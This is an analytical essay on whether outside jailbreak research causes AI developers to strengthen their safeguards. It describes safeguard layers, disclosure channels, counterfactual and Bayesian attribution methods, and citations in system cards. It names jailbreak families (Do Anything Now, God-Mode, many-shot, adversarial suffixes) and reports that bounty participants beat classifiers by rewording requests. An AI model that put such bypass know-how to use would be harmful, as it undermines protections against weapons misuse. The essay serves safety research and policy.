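# Did outside jailbreak research cause the change? Attributing improvements in AI developers' safeguards

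## Jailbreaks, safeguards and who tests them

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and other large AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or ransomware. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Researchers and hobbyists keep finding jailbreaks, and developers respond by strengthening their safeguards. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, including training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers, monitoring use, banning accounts, and limiting the programming interface that customers' software uses to reach the model.

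Some safeguards have become much harder to beat. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew. The second took over seven hours. Davies called time-to-break a rough metric, and his team had still broken every model it tried, but he thought the progress was real. He attributed it far more to targeted investment by the companies than to models getting smarter.

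That does not explain what guided the investment. Possible influences include the developer's own testing and outside research, meaning work by people the developer does not employ, such as academics, non-profits, government institutes and other companies.

Suppose a university group publishes a paper in March about a jailbreak that gets a certain model to answer 70 of 100 harmful requests, an attack success rate of 70%. In May the developer releases a new model, and the same jailbreak's success rate falls to 5%. The paper may have caused the improvement, if the developer's staff read it and trained the new model against the attack. But they may have begun a general hardening effort in January that would have stopped the attack anyway, or their own testers may have found the same weakness in February. A reader who has only the paper and the two models cannot tell which explanation is right.

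Funders and researchers need to know whether outside jailbreak research improved developers' safeguards, funders to judge whether grants for it lead to safer models and researchers to choose what to work on. The answer also matters to anyone deciding whether safety work must happen inside a company that builds frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

### What counts as a jailbreak

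Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described jailbreaks in July 2026 as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Kumari, in *Explained*, reports a wider definition from Microsoft, which covers any technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail. Under either definition, whether something is a jailbreak depends on what the developer set out to prevent. For example, Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. It does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal this prompt, so a trick that extracts it does not bypass a safeguard.

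A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Davies compared it to a recipe that a user can keep reusing, which matters because a harmful project usually takes many exchanges with the model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Any such cut-off is partly arbitrary, because a technique that falls from 80% to 70% is no longer counted but is still quite useful to an attacker.

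Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock, and developers have only recently begun to agree on a scale. Anthropic proposed a five-level severity rating for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft of its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then. Without a common scale, two developers can receive the same finding and disagree about whether it needs fixing.

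### Where a developer can respond

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can change the model itself. Developers teach refusal after the main training run by showing the model examples of good refusals and by rewarding the answers that human raters or other AI systems prefer. To fix a new weakness, they can add adversarial training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes this as a process in which staff search for failures by hand and with automated tools, study jailbreaks from real use, and put corrections into training. The Forum concedes that this may fail against novel attacks. Training can also make a model too cautious, so that it declines legitimate medical questions.

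Changing what surrounds a model is usually cheaper than changing the model itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines such system-level measures partly by the fact that they avoid expensive retraining. The most important of them is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote rules for permitted and restricted content, generated artificial training examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those examples. When a new jailbreak turns up, staff can add examples of it and train again. Some developers also use probes, very simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. Staff can retrain a probe quickly, but they generally have to do so for each new version of the model.

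Developers can also make a classifier stricter. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests out of caution, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for its model Claude Fable 5 than for earlier ones. Such a change would stop some jailbreaks from working even if nobody at the company had heard of them.

Other responses deal with users and accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model, lists offline detection and "threat disruption" as a layer behind refusals and classifiers. The model also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. The Forum's list of possible interventions includes ending a user's session, sending material to human reviewers and, in severe cases, going to the police.

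Developers can also act at the programming interface. Along with a question, customers' software can supply standing instructions, earlier turns of a conversation and tool results, all of which Timm and colleagues count among the parts of the input that an attack can manipulate. If attackers come to depend on one such feature, the developer can restrict or withdraw it. Finally, a developer can change a product setting or limit who gets a capability, as OpenAI did when it initially reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Product fixes sometimes visibly follow an outside finding. For example, OpenAI patched ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode in 2026 after researchers had bypassed it, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. That flaw exposed users' chat histories, so it was a data-security problem rather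 than a jailbreak.

Most large developers combine several of these measures, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, in which each layer may cover weaknesses in the one before. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested grew out of more than a year of work on such stacks, which they say began with Anthropic's and OpenAI's deployments of May and July 2025. Layering makes it harder to attribute improvements, because a jailbreak that stops working may have been blocked by a change in any one of the layers.

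### What an outsider can see

Outsiders can always send a prompt and see whether the model answers. Beyond that, what they can see depends on the layer.

| What the developer changes | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Retrains the model | A new model or version, if the developer announces one, and its test results; the training data stay private |
| Retrains a classifier or makes it stricter | A prompt that used to work now fails, usually with no explanation |
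| Changes monitoring or bans accounts | The banned user notices; the public may get an occasional summary |
| Removes an interface feature | Customers' software stops working as before, so the change is hard to hide |
| Changes a product setting | Often visible in the product itself |

The model and the classifiers, where developers do most of their work against jailbreaks, are thus among the hardest layers to inspect. The main public source on them is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and its change log lists revisions to the alignment section dated 9 September. Anyone who relies on a system card should therefore note which version they read.

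The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI, the maker of Grok, mentioned measures during safety training "without further detail". Even precise figures can leave the cause of an improvement unclear. OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques. The test set is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI's post does not give the origin of the jailbreaks in it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly criticises developers for describing their safeguards in their own terms and mostly by comparison with their previous model.

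Independent testing helps show what changed. Timm and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. With an expert choosing the combinations, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the older model and none on the newer one, while the numbers in the other four areas were similar or higher. This pattern suggests targeted work on biology, but the tests don't show which layer xAI altered or what prompted the change.

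Results also depend on what a tester tries. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. A company can therefore truthfully report in its system card that a model is robust on the same day that someone posts a successful jailbreak of it on social media.

### Who looks for weaknesses

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A developer's own staff can start earliest because they have the model before anyone else, and they increasingly automate the work. OpenAI said that for GPT-5.6 it had improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks found through "intensive automated red-teaming", and that before releasing Astra it retested the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. OpenAI mentions outside red-teaming in the same passage but does not say which jailbreaks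 its staff found and which came from outsiders.

Developers also hire testers. Gray Swan (2026), a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, runs private evaluations for AI developers and draws on a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. FAR.AI tests models before release for many frontier developers. Such contractors count as outside researchers in the sense used above, since the developer does not employ them, but they are an awkward case because the developer commissions the work and may keep the results private. Gray Swan contrasts its private evaluations with its public ones, which it pays for itself and over which it claims full editorial control.

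OpenAI names two government institutes among its partners, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Davies said that his team had worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its Constitutional Classifiers, in both cases finding and reporting attacks and helping to fix them.

Academics and non-profits mostly study models already on sale, and they publish their findings. Bounty hunters look for weaknesses in return for rewards, under programmes run by developers. Hobbyists trade jailbreaks in forums and chat groups, and professionals draw on their work. Timm and colleagues, for example, assembled their 67 attack components largely from published papers, public code and informal communities of this kind.

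These groups overlap. FAR.AI tests for developers under private arrangements and also publishes a leaderboard that ranks the same companies. The UK institute has run an attack competition with Gray Swan. A developer may therefore have learned of a weakness before the paper describing it was published.

### How a finding reaches the developer

Computer security has an established custom called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness tells the developer privately and publishes after an agreed delay. Timm and colleagues followed a version of it when they gave frontier companies an unredacted copy of their report before the public release, to correct errors and to inform security improvements.

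Few developers, though, provide a good channel for reporting jailbreaks privately. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address, and Google directs them to the feedback buttons in its products, which give no room to describe a method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have found that getting attention often takes a personal contact on the right team. They advocate a new system, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, but their description of the channels rests largely on the companies' published terms.

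Bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic cover jailbreaks that get models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement (a contract not to reveal findings without the developer's consent) and submit their findings for the company to grade. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone may submit without signing such an agreement. They may also publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

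A researcher may post a paper without warning the developer, and a hobbyist may put a working prompt on X. Developers do respond to public posts, at least narrowly. Timm and colleagues avoided copying published prompts word for word because, they say, developers patch exact attacks that have circulated widely, while the underlying method often still works in a new form. If that is right, the fixes easiest to trace to a public post may also do the least to block the underlying method.

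A finding can also reach a developer through an intermediary. The CERT Coordination Center, at the Software Engineering Institute, has received reports of software flaws since 1988 and arranged fixes among the companies affected. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. Developers also share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary March 2025 agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and the Forum gives jailbreaks as an example of what members may share. A developer can therefore fix a weakness that an outsider reported only to a competitor, and the outsider may never find out.

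## What it means for outside research to cause a change

A researcher who says her report caused a fix is making a claim about what would have happened without her work (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe that, so she has to infer it, and she must first decide exactly what she is claiming.

### Imagining the world without the work

The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known theory of causation based on counterfactuals. In its simplest form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out, a later event depends causally on an earlier one if the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. Lewis added a rule for working out what would have happened without the earlier event, which is to keep history as it was until just before that event, remove the event, and let things run on from there.

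Suppose hobbyists post a jailbreak in a forum in February, a university group writes a paper about it in March, and the developer, whose staff also read the forum, fixes it in April. Under Lewis's rule, a world without the paper still contains the February post, so the developer's staff still read it and fix the jailbreak in April. The rule excludes the argument that, because the group writes up everything the forum finds, without the paper there would probably have been no forum post and therefore no fix.

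The estimated effect of outside research depends on how much of it we imagine removing. Without one particular paper, another university might have published the same jailbreak a few weeks later. If there had been no outside research at all, the developer's own testers would not have had the published attacks they learned from. The effect of the whole field can therefore be much larger than the sum of the individual papers' effects, and a funder considering leaving the field needs a different estimate from one choosing between two grant applications.

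Economists who appraise public spending face the same problem. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for housing and regeneration projects in England, uses the term "reference case" for what would happen anyway. In its example, jobs in an area grow from 8,000 to 20,000 over ten years with a project, but would have grown to 15,000 without it. The project therefore adds 5,000 jobs, although a before-and-after comparison would give 12,000.

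The same calculation applies to the imaginary university paper, after which a jailbreak's success rate fell from 70% to 5%. If a hardening effort that began in January would have brought the rate down to 20% anyway, the paper accounts for only 15 points of the 65-point fall. The reference case can also get worse over time. If a new product feature would have pushed the rate up to 80%, the paper's effect is 75 points, which is more than the observed fall.

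### Four different claims

When researchers say that their work "led to" a fix, they may mean any of four things.

The strongest claim is that the fix would not have existed without the research. AI products are short-lived, so in practice this means that the developer would not have blocked the jailbreak before withdrawing the model. A weaker claim is that the fix would have come later. Researchers may also mean that it would have taken another form. For example, the developer might have blocked only one exact prompt, but the research led it to retrain a classifier against the general method instead. Finally, they may mean that the fix would have had lower priority. In that case, the developer's staff already knew about the weakness, but the research moved it ahead of other work. This usually leads to an earlier or more thorough fix.

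The first three of these claims closely match a later version of Lewis's theory, in which one event influences another if changes to the first would change "whether, when, and how" the second occurs. Critics think this counts too many things as causes. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described a forest that would have burned in January if December rain had not delayed the fire until February. He argued that common sense counts the rain as a cause of the delay but not of the fire. Likewise, a paper that moves a fix from June to May has caused a month's earlier protection, but it is misleading to say without qualification that it caused the fix, so it is better to name what changed.

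Outside research can also make the form of a change worse. If a report includes one striking prompt, staff may rush out a narrow block for that prompt and consider the problem solved, when their own slower work would have produced a broader defence. A report can also divert engineers from a more serious weakness. The Homes and Communities Agency tells appraisers to subtract such losses, which it calls displacement, before crediting a project with any benefit.

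### The rival explanations

Three other explanations compete with the outside report, and they are easier to test if they have exact definitions.

Internal work counts as already under way if the developer's staff started it before the report arrived and it would have blocked the jailbreak. This holds even if they didn't know about the jailbreak, as with the stricter classifiers that Anthropic gave Fable 5.

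Parallel discovery means that the developer's staff found the same weakness, before or after the outsider did, without learning of it from the outsider. An internal tester may, however, have started from a method in an older outside paper. Her discovery is then independent of the new report but still draws on outside research. Whether it weakens the case for crediting outsiders depends on whether the claim is about that report or outside research in general.

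Other pressures include launches, regulators and complaints from users. A company about to release a model may fix all its known weaknesses in a week. Such pressures can explain why a company acted when it did, but they seldom explain how its staff knew what to fix, so they usually combine with one of the other explanations. For instance, a launch might prompt staff to finally act on an outside report that had gone unread for months.

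### When either cause would have been enough

Sometimes two causes are each sufficient for the same result, which philosophers and lawyers call overdetermination. Suppose an outside report and an internal tester's finding reach the same engineer on the same morning, and either alone would have led her to fix the weakness. She would still have fixed it if either one had been missing. If a cause is something without which the result would not have happened, then neither caused the fix, which is absurd.

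Courts face this problem when two fires, either of which would have been enough, join and burn down a house. They usually apply the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes several revisions to this test. One counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was together sufficient for the harm. Under this revision, each fire is a cause, and so are both the report and the internal finding. Another describes the harm more finely, asking whether the house would have burned at that time and in that manner. With a fine enough description, though, almost anything counts as a cause. The same problem arises when a researcher claims credit because the fix would otherwise have differed in some tiny detail.

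In a different case, one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In a standard philosophical example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second, seeing this, lowers his gun. The first assassin clearly killed the dictator, although the dictator would have died anyway. An outside report often plays the same role as the first assassin's shot. If it arrives on Monday and the internal team drops its own analysis, which it would have finished by Friday, then the report caused the fix, and users got it four days earlier.

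Economists use the Shapley value to divide credit among several contributors. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it over counterfactual impact, which he defines as the value of the world with a person minus its value without them. In his example, Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

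It also reflects that a fix always needs the developer. In another of his examples, an organisation has one post to fill and two equally good applicants. The organisation gets two thirds of the value and each applicant gets one sixth. The same split applies when a developer must make the fix and either of two outside groups could have found the weakness. If only one group could have found it, that group and the developer each get half.

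However, the shares depend on who counts as one participant, even when the facts about the fix stay the same. Suppose an internal team and two outside groups would each have been enough on their own, and the developer's part in the repair is taken for granted. Each of the three then gets a third, so outside research gets two thirds in total. If the two outside groups count as one participant, outside research gets half.

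For a funder with one grant to give, the ordinary counterfactual is a better guide than the Shapley value, because a project can get a Shapley share of one half even if cancelling it would have made no difference. But if every group reasons this way and stops looking for a weakness because another group would find it, nobody will find it. A funder deciding about the whole field can avoid this problem by considering what would happen without the whole field.

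### How much time the work gained

Any estimate of what a developer would have done depends on several uncertain steps. In the legal entry's example, somebody destroys a tug's life preserver, and a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To conclude that the preserver would have saved him, a court must believe that somebody would have thought to use it, thrown it in time and got it near enough for him to reach. Similarly, for a developer to have fixed a jailbreak without outside research, its staff would have to have found the weakness, recognised it as serious and had time to repair it. When courts cannot settle such questions, they sometimes ask instead whether the act changed the chance of the harm. The same approach works for the time gained through outside research.

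In a simple model, an outsider reports a jailbreak on the day a product launches, and the developer fixes it at once. Without the report, the developer's staff would have had the same chance, p, of finding and fixing the weakness each month, with the fix taking effect at the end of that month. The developer withdraws the product after 12 months.

The report always gains the first month. It gains the second month only if the staff would have missed the weakness in the first, which has probability 1 − p. It gains the third only if they would have missed it twice, which has probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding up the twelve terms gives the expected gain:

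(1 − (1 − p)^12) / p months

| Monthly chance p | Expected gain | Chance that staff would have missed it all year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 4.7 months | about 7% |
| 0.02 | about 10.8 months | about 78% |

If p is 0.2, the researcher can reasonably claim that the fix would have come later without their work, but can hardly claim that it would never have existed. If p is 0.02, the second claim is probably true.

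A tenfold difference in p only slightly more than doubles the expected gain, because the gain can't exceed the product's remaining life. If the product lasted forever, the average gains would be 5 and 50 months. The limit matters even more when a report comes late. With three months of the product's life left, the expected gains are about 2.4 and 2.9 months. For short-lived products, the time gained therefore depends mostly on how early the report comes. This helps outsiders, who usually know the dates far better than they know p. A realistic value of p would have to come from measured rates of rediscovery, meaning how often two groups find the same flaw.

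The model treats p as constant, but a new paper on a related attack may lead a company's testers directly to the weakness. It also ignores other outsiders. If a second group had its own 20% monthly chance of finding and reporting the jailbreak, the combined chance would be 36%, and the expected gain from the first report would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.8. Finally, the model assumes that the developer acts on a report at once, which doesn't always happen. If staff read the report but don't fix the weakness, the gain is zero.

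The formula covers only 12 months, so it understates the benefit of a fix that also protects the next model, which may have the same weakness. It also ignores whether attackers would have found the jailbreak in that time. A month of earlier protection is worth little if none would have found it that month. Publication can even shorten the time attackers need, and the formula doesn't count that harm.

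### Testing a causal story against clues

The time-gained model concerns a hypothetical world. To establish what actually happened inside the company, investigators can use process tracing, a method social scientists use to explain single events, such as a country's tax reform, where there are too few cases for statistics. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes it as the "systematic examination of diagnostic evidence" in light of the investigator's hypotheses. He sets out four tests for clues and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer.

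A hoop test checks for a clue that must be present if the hypothesis is true. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", somebody drugs the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton on the night of the trainer's death. Only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for curry, so the test rules out the main outside suspect. For a jailbreak, the outside finding must have reached the developer before the fix was complete. If engineers finished on 1 March, and the paper appeared on 10 March with no earlier warning, the paper did not cause that fix. Passing the test proves little, because almost any fix to a popular model comes after some relevant paper.

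A smoking-gun test looks for a clue that would be surprising under every rival explanation. Suppose an outside paper contains an odd spelling mistake in one of its prompts, and the same mistake turns up in the developer's new training examples. An internal team working alone would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Failing to find such a clue is much weaker evidence that the paper had no influence, particularly when the training data are private. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, even finding one weakens the rival explanations without definitively ruling them out.

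Most clues are what Collier calls straws in the wind, which make a hypothesis somewhat more or less likely. A single test that confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest is doubly decisive, but BetterEvaluation says that evaluators rarely have such evidence. Investigators can sometimes reach the same conclusion by combining several weaker tests. Holmes needs only some fairly weak clues to show that the horse killed the trainer with a kick, because he has already cleared the human suspects with hoop tests.

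Which test a clue belongs to depends on background knowledge. A fix two weeks after a report is notable evidence that the report caused it if the developer normally updates its safeguards twice a year, but almost no evidence if it updates them every week.

Even conclusive evidence that a paper contributed to a fix, such as a spelling mistake copied from it, doesn't show how soon the internal team would have found the weakness on its own. A researcher who wants to claim that the paper sped up the fix needs evidence of both.

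### A worked example

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to do process tracing with numbers, using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. An investigator first assigns each hypothesis a probability, called its prior. For each clue, she then estimates the likelihood, which is how probable the clue would be if that hypothesis were true. She multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every hypothesis and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

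The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fixes a jailbreak two weeks after an outside group reports it, and cites the group's paper some months later. Three hypotheses could explain the fix. The "outside" hypothesis is that the fix would not have come when it did without the report. The "internal" hypothesis is that general hardening already under way produced the fix. The "parallel" hypothesis is that staff had found this particular weakness themselves and fixed it for that reason.

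| | Outside | Internal | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of a fix within two weeks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the first clue | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood of a later citation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability after both clues | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The quick fix raises the probability of "outside" from 0.30 to about 0.56, because it is three times as likely under that hypothesis as under either rival. The citation adds only about 0.05. Companies also cite papers that did not prompt their fixes, so a citation is nearly as likely under the rivals (0.4) as under "outside" (0.5). Fairfield and Charman report the statistician I. J. Good's view that this likelihood ratio, 5 to 4, is about the smallest difference in belief a person can reliably put a number on.

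They prefer to measure the strength of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The quick fix provides about 4.8 decibels of evidence and the citation about 1. They suggest roughly 30 decibels for decisive evidence, or a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1.

Neither clue helps distinguish between the two rival explanations. "Internal" is two and a half times as likely as "parallel" both before and after considering the clues. Finding out which is the real competitor would require a different kind of evidence.

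The result depends heavily on the priors. A sceptic who starts "outside" at 0.1 ends at about 0.29 on the same evidence, and an enthusiast who starts at 0.6 ends at about 0.85. Equal priors of one third give 0.65. Fairfield and Charman recommend trying several sets of priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own priors. The result also depends on the likelihoods. If the developer changes its safeguards so often that a fix within two weeks has a likelihood of 0.5 under both rival explanations, the first clue raises "outside" only from 0.30 to 0.34.

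The calculation also treats the two clues as independent under each hypothesis. The likelihood of the citation should instead depend on both the hypothesis and the quick fix. A company that fixed the weakness within two weeks of the report may well have had staff who read the report closely, whatever started work on the fix. Such staff might be equally likely to cite the paper under all three hypotheses, in which case the citation adds nothing and the answer stays at 0.56.

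Treating repeated evidence as independent causes a larger error. Suppose ten later documents copy the citation from one another. Multiplying the odds by 5 to 4 for each document would raise the probability of "outside" to about 0.92, although together they contain no more information than the first.

Another weakness is that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete. Fairfield and Charman insist on concrete rivals because the favoured hypothesis could be false in too many ways for anyone to say how likely a clue would be if it were false. If a new rival turns up, the investigator has to start again with new priors. Suppose the investigator learns that the developer launched a new model in the week of the fix. If "launch" gets a prior of 0.1, taken from "internal", and likelihoods of 0.6 for the quick fix and 0.4 for the citation, the final probability of "outside" drops from 0.62 to 0.56.

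The hypotheses must also be mutually exclusive, but real causes often act together. For example, a report may speed up a hardening effort that was already half done. Fairfield and Charman handle this by adding mixed hypotheses, such as "both, but mostly internal". This keeps the calculation valid, but the investigator then has to define "mostly".

Statements by interested parties need particular care. If a developer says that an outside report prompted its fix, Fairfield and Charman would advise the investigator to treat the evidence as "the developer said this" and estimate how likely the company would be to say it under each hypothesis. A company that wants good relations with researchers might say it even if its own team had found the problem first. The same caution applies to a researcher who tells a funder that her report was decisive.

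Fairfield and Charman admit that any such numbers are partly arbitrary, and they think the method is most useful for locating disagreements. The sceptic at 0.29 and the enthusiast at 0.85 agree about both clues. They differ only about how likely the developer was to be handling the problem before the report arrived, so that is what they should investigate.

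## Citations in system cards and defence papers

In the invented example, the citation was weak evidence, because a company may cite a paper that did not prompt its fix. Real citations vary a good deal in how strongly they suggest that a paper prompted a safeguard. A developer may cite a paper in a parenthesis with five others as background reading, or its staff may name the paper when explaining why they built a safeguard.

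### A small sample

Four documents from two developers illustrate the range. Two are research papers by Anthropic staff about the company's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a more robust version that uses less compute. The other two are OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and its *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary released with GPT-6 Astra.

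The table counts references to research on breaking models' safeguards or measuring how easily they break. It leaves out work on defences, and papers that share an author with the document citing them.

| Document | All references | Outside jailbreak work | What the citing authors use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 50 | 13 | Background (6), examples of attacks to stop (3), building tests (3), support for a design choice (1) |
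| Cunningham and colleagues | 32 | 2 | Evidence that jailbreaks make a model less capable (2) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | 17 | 1 | A test (1) |
| OpenAI, Astra overview | No list | 0 | None |

The three reference lists have 99 entries in total, and 16 of these are outside jailbreak work. Those 16 entries cover 14 different works, because one benchmark, StrongREJECT, appears in all three lists. Another reader might classify one or two entries differently.

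These numbers mostly reflect the type of document. Researchers are expected to review the literature in a paper, while a company can cite as little as it likes in a system card. The numbers therefore don't establish that outside research influenced Anthropic's classifiers thirteen times as much as it influenced GPT-5, or that its influence at OpenAI had vanished by 2026. A sample from two companies also can't show how Google, Meta or SpaceXAI treat outside work.

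The line between inside and outside research is also blurry. Sharma and colleagues cite many-shot jailbreaking in five places, more than any other attack, but Anthropic published that attack itself in 2024. The count excludes it because the two papers share several authors. On the other hand, three of Sharma's co-authors on the classifier paper are from Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and another is an independent researcher. Their contribution appears in the author list but not in the references.

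### Benchmarks

StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark that Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, appears in all three documents. Sharma and colleagues drew attacks from it, Cunningham and colleagues cited it on how jailbreaks degrade a model's abilities, and OpenAI used it to test GPT-5.

OpenAI used a modified version of the StrongREJECT benchmark. Its staff inserted known jailbreaks into requests from the company's own refusal tests, then had its own graders judge the answers. In the card for the later GPT-5.1, OpenAI more accurately calls the test an "adaptation" of StrongREJECT.

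The results show almost no improvement to explain. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to between 99.5% and 99.9% of the test prompts, depending on the category, compared with between 98.5% and 99.5% for its predecessor, o3. The faster version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in three of the four categories.

The same card reports a larger improvement on a different test, a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI assembled from a campaign in which red-teamers with relevant PhDs tried to get help with biological weapons. Relying on training alone, o3 gave acceptable answers to 82.9% of these prompts and GPT-5's reasoning version to 92.1%. That campaign is a better place than StrongREJECT to look for what drove the improvement.

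A good score on an old benchmark is also weak evidence that a model can resist new attacks. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, several groups of researchers reported jailbreaking GPT-5 after its release.

The StrongREJECT citation therefore supports a fairly weak claim, that outside researchers influenced what OpenAI measured. Repeating the citation adds little support, as with the copied citations in the worked example, because OpenAI's staff reuse text from one card to the next. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards define jailbreaks in nearly identical words before describing the test. An addendum to the GPT-5 card, about sensitive conversations, has StrongREJECT as its only reference, which is there because OpenAI kept the test.

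The citation also doesn't show how the benchmark reached OpenAI. Sam Toyer, who co-wrote the benchmark paper, also co-wrote an OpenAI paper on resisting attacks, which Sharma and colleagues cite. OpenAI's staff may have learned about the benchmark directly from him, in which case his connection to OpenAI mattered more than the published paper.

Measurement can affect a safeguard more directly, as Anthropic's 2025 paper shows. Sharma and colleagues built a large set of jailbreak attempts by following a published method for combining simple attacks. They took these attacks from StrongREJECT and other published work, Anthropic's internal red-teaming, and standard ways of transforming text. They then used the set to choose the classifiers' thresholds, the scores at which the classifiers block something. They picked the thresholds that caught the most attempts without refusing too many harmless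 requests.

Here outside work helped determine the thresholds of the safeguard itself. But the same set also contained attacks from Anthropic's own staff, and the thresholds might have been much the same without the published attacks.

### Attacks the defence was meant to stop

A reference to an attack is more informative when a defence's developers say they set out to stop that attack. Sharma and colleagues gave two outside examples of the universal jailbreaks that worried them: the family of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which had circulated online, and "God-Mode", from a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny. They also expected that a classifier checking the model's answers would help against the adversarial-suffix attack from a 2023 academic paper.

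Sharma and colleagues' explanation of why they chose classifiers is the most useful passage in the sample for attribution. They wrote that adversarial training still left models open to universal jailbreaks, citing many-shot jailbreaking and the adversarial-suffix attack. They added that in their own preliminary experiments, the training had not reliably carried over between settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. They said, "These limitations led us to explore classifier-based safeguards".

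Sharma and colleagues gave three reasons, one from the 2023 paper by outside researchers, one from an earlier Anthropic paper and one from their own experiments. Without the 2023 paper, the other two reasons would remain, and Anthropic would probably have tried classifiers anyway. The company also had another motive, since the work was done under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on managing the risks of more capable models. The passage is good evidence that Sharma and colleagues had outside attacks in mind, but poor evidence that any one attack was necessary to prompt the work.

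The invented numbers from the worked example help show why. Suppose a defence paper cites an outside attack as a motive, and the likelihood of this is 0.5 if the outside work made the difference, 0.2 if a general hardening effort produced the defence, and 0.4 if staff had found the same weakness themselves. The probability of "outside" then rises from 0.30 to about 0.45, "internal" falls from 0.50 to about 0.30, and "parallel" rises slightly, from 0.20 to about 0.24.

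Naming the attack mainly counts against "internal", the idea that staff were just tightening everything, because it shows they had a particular weakness in mind. It does much less to separate "outside" from "parallel". Staff who discovered a weakness themselves would probably still cite the published paper about it, because leaving it out would look careless.

The results of Anthropic's bounty programme are consistent with the classifiers having stopped the attacks they were meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and found that the successful reports did not rely on established techniques such as many-shot jailbreaking or God-Mode. Participants mostly succeeded by rewording questions until they sounded harmless, or by getting very long answers that scored points because of their length. However, Anthropic had told participants how the system worked,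 so some may not have tried well-known attacks that they expected to fail.

### Defences that resemble published ones

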